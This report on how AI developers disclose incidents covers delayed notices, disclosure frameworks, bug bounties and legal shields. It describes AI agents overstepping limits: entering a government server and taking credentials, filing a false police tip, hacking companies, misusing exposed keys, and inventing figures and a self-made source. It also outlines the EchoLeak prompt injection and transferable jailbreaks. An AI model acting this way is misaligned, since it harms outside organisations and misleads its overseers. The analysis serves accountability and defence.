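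Documents tabled in the Australian parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* show that OpenAI e-mailed its notice at 2:42 am on 10 September to an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff read the message in a daily check almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline at 6 pm. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

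The e-mail announced a "security vulnerability". It explained that an OpenAI model had run instructions on the server, but its opening made an intrusion look like a routine flaw report. OpenAI may have chosen the address because of its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which says it generally follows the recipient's own procedure and prefers security mailboxes when reporting flaws in other companies' software. That works for a flaw nobody has used, but an agency needs a phone call if an AI agent has already entered its server. OpenAI also had better contacts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and did not raise the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays a Guardian Australia report.

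A sender can avoid this by treating a notice as delivered only when a person has replied. If nobody replies within a few hours, the sender should call the national cybersecurity agency next. In this case, Australia's agency heard from Services Australia five days after the e-mail.

In the notice, OpenAI also reported no evidence that the model had accessed "patient-level records, personal information or credentials". On 28 September it stated that the model had retrieved credentials. By then, a briefing for the responsible minister had repeated the original claim. If OpenAI learned about the credentials only after it wrote the e-mail, the agency needed a correction the same day so that someone could find out which passwords to change.

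Three other Australian bodies were affected, and OpenAI found all four cases in mid-August. It told the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). The institute's case was the mildest, because the agents failed to get past its access controls and apparently downloaded only public material. Even so, agencies benefit from knowing about failed break-ins, and OpenAI could have written the institute a short message in minutes.

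OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Fischer and Presta report that the company admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI now notifies affected parties immediately and sends regular updates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The company is also reviewing its agents' test runs back to November 2025. It is setting up a taskforce of outside Australian experts, which is due to propose better reporting rules by the end of the year.

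### The false tip and the visa forms

At the same inquiry, Anthropic's head of safeguards said the company would have told the government of any breach "within a matter of days or sooner". The next day, Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about a false tip that it had found about nine days earlier.

The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). One page was about an unsolved murder, and the model filled in the form there, claiming to recall "someone matching the description in the area". Its instructions forbade creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms.

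The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it. They still called the two-month delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Most of those two months passed before Anthropic knew, so a faster notice would have helped little. But if the form had not had a spam filter, detectives could have spent the summer looking for a witness who did not exist.

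Anthropic published a report on 9 October that covered this case, the 20 visa applications and several others. In some of the others, its models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands or bypassed restrictions on public data. Anthropic wrote that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact". It didn't name the outside organisations because some had asked it not to. The public learned who they were only when the police issued a press release and a State Department spokesman confirmed the visa applications, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*.

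An affected organisation may have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a flaw it hasn't repaired. OpenAI also lets affected organisations decide whether to be named. But nobody can check a claim of minimal impact without knowing who to ask, and the company that caused the incident is poorly placed to judge the impact on others. A reasonable compromise is to publish the date, the kind of organisation and the damage for every case, and to give the names to an independent reviewer who confirms the description.

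### Gemini, the wiki and OpenAI's framework

Two companies told the public about incidents only after outsiders had found them. Google's model Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to disclose this, until the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. That was the delay in telling the public, and the three companies may have heard sooner. If Google warned them promptly, the delay mainly kept outsiders from learning from the case. Otherwise, the companies may have gone those weeks without knowing they had been hacked.

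OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers in the spring of 2026. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted pages and found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They published their report on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Its leadership had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

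OpenAI had regarded the posts as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals or instructions, and thought they resembled cases it had already shared. It had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. The distinction may help researchers, but it is a bad way to decide whom to tell. The wiki's operator had thousands of unwanted pages regardless of how OpenAI classified the cause. Staff should first ask whether the agent did anything to someone else's property, and notify the owner if it did.

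OpenAI also argued that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets reporting deadlines, but conceded that the wiki case fits none of the Code's categories.

The promised framework appeared on 16 September, in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case. Senior safety and alignment staff then decide whether to investigate and publish, and place the case in one of three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*:

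| Track | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, which may involve notifying outsiders | None |

OpenAI's reports describe what happened, any harm and how the company discovered the behaviour. OpenAI can publish before it has fully explained a case. This should improve on its earlier practice, which it called ad hoc in a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It had often waited until it had several cases to report together, or until it released a new model and could add the cases to the documentation.

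OpenAI published six cases with the framework. In one, a model searched for exposed access keys, used them without permission to look for a company's earnings, and invented the figures when it still couldn't find them. In another, a model uploaded its own file to the internet so it could cite the file as a source. The oldest case dated from October 2025, about 11 months before publication. OpenAI cautioned that the six cases don't indicate how often such behaviour occurs.

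The framework's main weakness is that its last track has no deadline. OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone in that track, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The targets therefore apply to simpler cases, while OpenAI can take as long as it likes with those that have outside victims. Two days after the launch, an employee in the Australian minister's office asked Services Australia which track the Medicare breach was in and whether OpenAI would publish it. An affected organisation shouldn't have to guess this from news reports. The framework would be more useful if it separated publication, which can follow an investigation, from private notice, which should have a deadline in hours.

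OpenAI's own staff currently decide what it tells outsiders. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators.

### Two breaches of user data

Agents did not cause any of the best-known leaks of ChatGPT users' data. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ordinary caching software showed some users other people's data. ChatGPT's servers kept user information in a cache, a fast temporary store, and shared a limited number of connections to it. If someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next person to use that connection could receive it. A change OpenAI made that morning greatly increased the number of cancelled requests.

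Some users saw the titles of strangers' conversations. For about 1.2 per cent of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period, the fault may also have exposed names, e-mail and payment addresses, card expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline the same day. On 24 March it published an explanation of the cause, the period, the types of data and the share of subscribers involved, and it contacted those affected. Both intervals were short by the standards of the 2026 cases.

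Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, partly because of the breach, and the service returned a month later. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations, including failing to report the breach to it. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, so the decision should not be cited as settled law. The practical lesson for operators is that a public explanation doesn't replace a report to the regulator.

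The second breach began at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier that tracked how people used OpenAI's website for API customers. On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had copied some of its data. It told OpenAI that it was investigating, but did not share the affected data with OpenAI until 25 November. OpenAI told its customers and the public the next day. The data included names, e-mail addresses, approximate locations and account numbers, but no conversations, passwords, access keys or payment details.

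In its notice, OpenAI warned customers about phishing, because a criminal who knows someone's name, e-mail address and account number can write a convincing fake message from OpenAI. It did not ask them to replace passwords or keys, since none had been taken. OpenAI also stopped using Mixpanel.

Most of the delay here was the 16 days between the supplier discovering the leak and handing over the data. OpenAI could not tell customers what had leaked until it had that data. A retailer that sends customer data to an analytics company depends on it in the same way, and should require the company to give a first warning and to provide the affected records within a fixed time, such as 48 hours. The retailer should also ask whether the company needs names and e-mail addresses.

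### Early notice or verified notice

Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had learned it is "better to inform, even with partial information". Nine days later, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, described a stricter test for disclosure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports him saying that OpenAI contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is "confident" it has identified an incident. He did not commit to a deadline.

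Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, had said that his and other governments wanted details immediately so that they could understand events in real time. Australia's prime minister had objected to the delay and the public mailbox. Lehane replied that some governments want a deep analysis and others want to know at once. He agreed that OpenAI should have been much faster in Australia and thought governments should set legal deadlines.

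OpenAI's caution has a practical basis. Its review covered 50 petabytes of data, with AI flagging material for people to check. Anthropic's search of its own records also flagged millions of harmless transcripts. If a company warned outside organisations about every flag, they would soon stop reading its warnings. But a person can usually check within hours whether a trace shows an agent on someone else's server. Working out how the agent got in, what it took and why takes weeks, and the affected organisation doesn't need all of that to start responding.

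The recipient can also answer some of these questions faster. Services Australia needed five days to confirm a flaw that OpenAI had known about for at least 29. If the e-mail had arrived on 12 August and the agency had worked at the same pace, the portal would have been offline by 17 August instead of 15 September. Any attacker could have found the same way in during those four extra weeks. Delay can also destroy evidence. If an organisation deletes access logs after 90 days, a notice that arrived on day 83 would have left it one week to save them.

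The formula for alert thresholds also applies to deciding when to give notice. Suppose that checking a false alarm costs the recipient $1,000, and that leaving a real flaw open costs it $500 a day on average. Waiting 29 days then costs $14,500 if the flaw is real, so the sender should give notice as soon as it is more than about 6.5 per cent sure (1,000/15,500). The figures are invented, but the threshold stays low unless false alarms are very expensive or the delay is very short.

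Early notice to users is harder to justify. If 100,000 customers each spend ten minutes dealing with a mistaken warning, they lose nearly 17,000 hours in total, and some will ignore the next warning. The retailer should tell the affected customers once it knows which data leaked. Before then, it can warn a wider group only if they can do something useful in the meantime.

Early notices will contain mistakes, so each statement needs a label, such as confirmed, likely or unknown. The sender can also promise an update on a set day. A statement marked "likely" is easy to correct if it proves wrong, but a mistaken reassurance, such as the one about credentials, is worse because the reader may stop investigating.

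Lawyers may have some reason to resist disclosure because, as Hoefer points out, a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew is also valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor. That risk is a reason to limit the first notice to facts such as "our agent read these files at 4:40 am", which help the recipient without discussing fault. Silence is hard to justify on these grounds, because the date on which the company finally gave notice will also be evidence.

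### When publication should wait

Private notice should never wait for a fix, because the recipient often has to make that fix. It is sometimes right to delay publication until the problem is repaired. For example, if the retailer finds that its refund tool accepts other customers' order numbers, thieves would learn how to use the flaw from a public description released before the repair.

Once attackers know about a flaw, there is no longer a reason to delay disclosure, because waiting only keeps the information from people who could protect themselves. Under its 2025 disclosure policy, OpenAI normally discloses flaws in another company's software publicly only with that company's consent. The policy allows exceptions, for example if there is credible evidence that someone is exploiting the flaw, if the other company doesn't respond or if the law requires disclosure.

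In the Medicare case, the agency's security chief wrote on 18 September that he would ask OpenAI to promise to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". The portal had been offline for three days, so a public statement could no longer help anyone break into it. The agency was still checking its logs and might reasonably have wanted another week. But such an agreement gives each side a veto and has no end date, which suits two organisations that would both rather avoid bad press. A fixed publication date is better, with an extension only if one side gives a reason in writing.

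Police may also ask an operator to delay notice, for example while they trace someone who is still using stolen data. Many American breach laws let operators delay telling customers if police say that notice would harm an investigation. The operator should get the request in writing, with an officer's name and an end date, and check whether it covers reports to regulators, since those deadlines usually still apply. It should also ask whether police would accept a partial notice. In the January leak, the retailer could tell customers to freeze their credit files without revealing how the attacker got in or what the police know.

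## Handling outside flaw reports and sharing lessons between companies

Security researchers, customers and other companies find some of the flaws in an operator's product, and an operator that ignores or threatens them may not learn of the next flaw until an attacker exploits it. The usual procedure is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the operator privately and the two agree on when to publish.

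### From report to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers that the example service's refund tool accepts another customer's order number. The procedure has five steps:

1. Receipt. The retailer's disclosure policy gives an address that someone reads every day. A person replies within a few days and asks the researcher not to open more orders than necessary.
2. Reproduction. Staff repeat the researcher's steps on a test copy. They also search the traces for anyone who has used the flaw, since that could start a reporting deadline.
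3. Severity. Many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easy it is to exploit and what an attacker gains.
4. Fix. Engineers make the tool check who owns the order, and the researcher tests the repair.
5. Publication. Both sides describe the flaw on the agreed date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows companies 90 days. A fixed date keeps a company from postponing the repair indefinitely.

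A public warning can leave out details of the flaw. On 2 December 2026 three US agencies confirmed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but did not name the affected systems, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). The agencies told organisations to speed up their upgrades without showing attackers where to look. However, without those details, outsiders can't check the agencies' conclusion that there is no immediate and widespread threat.

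### EchoLeak

Some AI flaws fit this procedure well. In January 2025 the security company Aim told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's e-mails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an e-mail that made Copilot leak internal data, without the employee clicking on anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that no customers had been affected. The two companies made the flaw public in June. It was listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711, just as a flaw in a browser or database would be. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5. Unlike the government, Microsoft assumed that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component.

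The repair took about five months, much longer than Project Zero's 90-day disclosure deadline. Fortune reported in June 2025 that Microsoft tried a fix in April and then found related problems in May, and that Aim waited for the complete repair before publishing. Waiting was reasonable because the April fix was incomplete.

EchoLeak was easy to treat as an ordinary software flaw because data visibly left the company, one vendor controlled the whole product, and engineers could block the leak outside the model. Many AI flaws lack at least one of these features.

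### Where AI flaws fit badly

A model's output varies, so staff may fail to reproduce a real flaw. If an attack on the refund assistant works once in 50 tries, an engineer who tries it once has a 98 per cent chance of seeing it fail and may close the report. The engineer would need about 150 tries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work (0.98^149 ≈ 0.05). The report should therefore state how often the researcher tried the attack, how often it worked and which version of the product was running.

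For the same reason, a fix may only make an attack less likely to work. Suppose a new filter reduces the success rate from 1 in 50 to 1 in 1,000. The retailer's engineers will probably see no successes in an afternoon of testing, but an attacker whose software makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The retailer should write down the success rate it will accept before it calls a flaw fixed, and it should also add a limit outside the model, such as having the refund tool check who owns the order.

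The same flaw can also affect several companies' models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used openly available models to develop texts that bypassed safeguards, some of which also worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. A researcher who reports such a flaw to only one company leaves the others exposed, and publishing when that company is ready endangers the slower ones. The retailer has a smaller version of this problem. If the cause lies in the supplier's model, the retailer can protect its own refund tool, but only the supplier can warn its other customers.

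In ordinary software security, coordinators handle flaws that affect many vendors, and the US government has begun to expand this system. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War, collects reports of software flaws that AI has discovered, checks them and removes duplicates, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. It then passes them on through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure. The White House (2026) also expects it to reduce duplicate scanning. Gold Eagle is meant for flaws that AI finds in software, not flaws in AI models, so a jailbreak that works on four chatbots would need a separate, similar service.

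### Standard reports and protection for researchers

Longpre and colleagues proposed such a service in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), along with two other changes.

The first is a standard flaw report. It would cover the system and version, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the policy it breaks, its severity, how common it probably is and who else it may affect. The last two fields are included because results can vary between runs and several models can share a flaw. The form would also accept flaws that don't involve an attacker, such as an assistant giving worse advice to people who write in poor English. Security teams often have no procedure for such reports.

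The second change is for providers to run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow published rules. Without that promise, researchers who test a safeguard may break the provider's terms of use and risk a lawsuit or a closed account. Since 2022, the US Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law. It is less clear whether "security research" includes getting a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice.

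A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. A researcher who tests the retailer's assistant also sends prompts to the supplier's model, and the supplier could ban the retailer's account because of those prompts. The retailer should therefore ask its supplier to accept the same rules before inviting anyone to test.

Clear rules mostly prevent attackers from claiming to be researchers as soon as they are caught, a risk companies may raise as an objection. The retailer can limit protection to people who use test accounts, stop as soon as they have shown the flaw, keep no customer data and report within a few days, none of which a thief who has taken 50 refunds has done.

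### What bug bounties pay for

Most large developers pay for some flaw reports, but their programmes differ in which AI flaws they accept:

- Google's reward programme for AI products, which started in October 2025, covers attacks that make a product take harmful actions or leak data. It excludes jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text, which users can report within the product.
- Anthropic has offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, methods that get round its safeguards on a whole class of dangerous questions.
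- OpenAI has a security programme with a maximum of $100,000 and, since March 2026, a separate safety programme. The safety programme accepts text that hijacks a user's agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time.

OpenAI's threshold saves staff from investigating attacks they can't reproduce. But it excludes an attack that works once in 50 tries, and someone who tries that attack on 50 customers has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A company can keep a high threshold for payment, but should still read the reports that fall below it.

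A deployer doesn't need a large budget to pay for flaw reports. The retailer could offer $500 to $5,000 for flaws that expose records or let someone move money, and accept all other reports without payment. Payment will bring in more reports of these flaws, so the retailer also needs staff to read everything that comes in.

### How companies share incidents and near-misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. AI companies now have several ways to pass on such warnings, but there is little published evidence that they use any of them.

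Leading developers share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The NIST workshop slides list three kinds of shared information: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as signs of an attempt to steal a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as advanced hacking skills. The Forum has no role in mandatory reporting. The slides do not cover how many items members have exchanged or whether an exchange ever stopped an attack. It is also not obvious which category would cover an agent that breaks its operator's rules when no attacker is involved.

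The slides also warn against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger legal reporting duties. This is a real concern because a company that asks other members about a strange event may create a record of when it "became aware" of an incident. But a company can also use the distinction between voluntary sharing and legal reporting to share an incident only through the voluntary scheme when the law requires a report.

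The retailer can't join the Forum, which is for frontier developers. Retailers have their own centre for sharing security threats. SC Media's *Expiration of CISA 2015 would undermine AI action plan* notes that the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a centre dedicated to AI.

NIST, the NSA and CISA also accept voluntary reports of control incidents and near-misses. Such reports could reveal repeated failures. Hoefer argues that they could also give evaluators real behaviour to test for and show insurers which precautions reduce risk. So far these benefits are only potential. Emil Michael, whom the Super Intelligence Force put in charge of a reporting process, described progress on it in November. The Force's meeting with AI companies on 3 December produced dates for internal controls and auditors, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*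 (2026) does not list a reporting protocol among the results.

Public databases of AI incidents differ in what they include. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from the public and includes events that nearly caused harm. AIAAIC also includes events with the potential to cause harm. The monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) searches reputable media and counts only actual harm. If the payment system rejected a batch of split refunds before any money moved, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC might list the event, but the OECD monitor would not. All three can list only what someone makes public, and retailers rarely publicize failed refunds.

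According to Sidhu and colleagues, established high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near-misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven, had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses.

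### Why companies hold back

As with early notices to affected organisations, the details that make a report useful to other operators also help anyone who wants to sue the company.

Suppose a company has a near-miss. Writing a useful report takes $20,000 of staff time and raises the chance of losing a $5 million lawsuit by one percentage point, an expected cost of $50,000. In return, the company gets advice worth $10,000, so reporting leaves it $60,000 worse off. If the report helps 40 other operators each avoid $5,000 of damage, they gain $200,000 in total, and the report is worth much more than it costs overall.

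| | Cost to the company | Benefit to the company | Benefit to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legal protection | $70,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Full protection from lawsuits over the report | $20,000 | $10,000 | $200,000 |

The figures are invented, but they show why legal protection may not be enough. Even with full protection, the company would lose $10,000 by reporting. It needs either a benefit in return, such as access to other members' reports, or a legal requirement to file.

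### Three kinds of protection

California's SB 53, the US task force and the aviation system each protect the person or company that reports in a different way.

| | SB 53 | Relief urged in November 2026 | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Frontier developers | Companies hit by AI-driven attacks; possibly AI developers | Pilots, air traffic controllers and other individuals |
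| Protection | Reports exempt from public records requests | Less enforcement by federal agencies, for 12 months | Names removed; penalty waived |
| Main conditions | None beyond filing the report | Unclear | Unintentional breach, reported within 10 days; no crime or accident |
| What can still happen | Fines and lawsuits | Lawsuits and action by states | A finding of a violation |

SB 53's exemption from public records requests does not give the developer immunity, and a court could still order the developer to hand over its own logs and e-mails. The law therefore does little about the $50,000 in the example. The public must also wait for evidence of use, since the state's first anonymised summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

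Accounts of the November relief disagree about whom it would protect. An administration spokesperson said the Super Intelligence Force had discussed ways for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* likewise describes leniency for companies when an AI-driven attack overwhelms their defences. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk, citing a Bloomberg interview with an unnamed official, instead presents the relief as a way to get AI companies to report serious incidents. The official said agencies should limit liability for 12 months, possibly longer.

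The first two accounts support each other, so the relief most clearly covers victims. Regulators may be more lenient with the retailer if somebody else's agent breaks into its systems, but the retailer shouldn't expect the same treatment if its own assistant breaks into another company. The Force has only recommended the relief to agencies, and it can't stop customers or states from suing.

An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, gives firmer protection to companies that exchange signs of cyberattacks and methods of defence. CNA reported in November that the Act was due to expire in December 2026. Even if Congress extends it, a company that wants to share a case in which its own agent broke the rules should first ask a lawyer whether the Act covers this, because it was written for information about outside threats.

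The aviation system grew partly out of the 1974 crash. The US aviation regulator started it in 1975 but soon recognised that pilots would hesitate to confess to the body that could punish them, so NASA has received the reports since 1976. It removes identifying details before sharing anything. If a breach was unintentional and the person reported it within ten days, the regulator can still record a violation but normally imposes no fine or suspension. NASA has received more than two million reports.

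AI developers could copy the independent recipient and the short deadline, but they would find it harder to report anonymously. Hundreds of thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, whereas only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If a report described how 700 agents attacked a platform for sharing models, readers could identify the developer even without its name. Anonymous reports would work better for deployers, because thousands of shops have similar assistants.

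### Whether protection shields negligence

People harmed by an AI product have good reason to distrust confidential reports. If a company can escape punishment by filing one, it may spend less on preventing the next incident, while its victims never learn that it had been warned. This objection is particularly strong now because courts have yet to settle what companies owe for their AI agents' actions, so immunity would excuse companies from duties that haven't been defined. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that experts and policymakers want AI companies to face consequences, but that existing laws may offer no clear answer.

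Supporters of protection can reply that a law can shield the report without shielding the facts. A customer who sues the retailer would still get the traces, the system prompts and the engineers' messages, but could not use the retailer's analysis of its mistakes as an admission of fault. The customer would lose something, since the analysis may be the only readable explanation of 500 pages of logs.

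The aviation rules limit the problem further by excluding crimes, accidents and deliberate breaches. An AI scheme could also withhold protection from companies that file late, hide evidence or fail to tell an affected organisation. A retailer whose payment system blocked five split refunds could then report the near-miss safely. A developer that told nobody for a month after learning that its agent had entered a government server would get no protection.

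With such limits, protecting companies that report near-misses is worthwhile, because nobody has been harmed and the authorities might otherwise learn nothing. The case for protecting a company after its product has hurt someone is much weaker. The November proposal has no published conditions of this kind, so it is hard to defend as a model for AI developers. Leniency towards the victims of an unusually capable attack is easier to justify.

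### How well the rules fit real incidents

Reporting rules fail if companies can't tell what to count. Sidhu and colleagues ask when one incident ends and another begins, and how to count a failure that recurs or affects many deployments of the same model. If a bad prompt causes 9,000 wrong refunds, a retailer could report one incident or 9,000. If a supplier's model causes the same fault in 50 shops, regulators might receive 50 reports of one problem, or none if each shop saw too few cases to notice it. A sensible reporting form would have separate fields for the common cause, the number of events and the number of people affected.

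Databases also sort incidents differently, some by cause and others by harm. Sidhu and colleagues consider this useful because each method helps answer different questions. They worry more about conflicting legal definitions, which determine what a company must do, and about the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting. They propose a common reporting template, which would be most useful if regulators in several countries accepted it.

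Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, tried to measure how well the rules work. They took 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, after excluding deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes. They then used software to search the public accounts for keywords suggesting compliance with the EU's AI Act, the GDPR and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. They treated words such as "recall" or "shutdown" as evidence that the operator had withdrawn a system.

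| Evidence in public accounts | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| No sign of the monitoring the AI Act requires after release | 77.1% |
| No sign of a serious-incident report, where the researchers considered one applicable | 82.9% |
| Some recall, suspension or removal of the system | 57.5% |
| Too little evidence to judge compliance with the GDPR, among the 219 incidents it covered | 92.2% |
| Discovered by the company's own monitoring | 5.0% |

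These figures describe public evidence and don't prove any breach. The AI Act's monitoring and reporting duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply when the incidents happened, so companies that didn't report them usually broke no law. A company could also have filed every report on time and in confidence, without any keyword appearing in the press.

Of the 24 incidents that companies discovered themselves, 21 showed at least partial compliance with the monitoring rule, compared with 24 of the 456 that outsiders discovered. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that the internal group is small and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. A more basic problem is that the comparison is partly circular. Their test for monitoring used the method of detection as one of its inputs, so an incident found by a company's own monitors was likely to count as evidence of monitoring.

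The 5 per cent figure is weak evidence of how many failures companies catch. Suppose companies discover half of all failures and outsiders discover the other half. If only one in 20 of the companies' discoveries becomes public, along with all of the outsiders', companies would account for just 4.8 per cent of the failures on the public record (0.025/0.525).

The study does show that outsiders can rarely tell from public accounts whether the required safeguards existed. GovAI's recommendations, as Hoefer summarises them, would improve the evidence by extending reporting rules to near-misses and encouraging early, candid reports. Researchers would also need access to regulators' files to test whether such rules work. They could then check whether companies had reported known incidents to regulators, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, how soon they had done so, and whether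 anyone outside the company changed a safeguard as a result.
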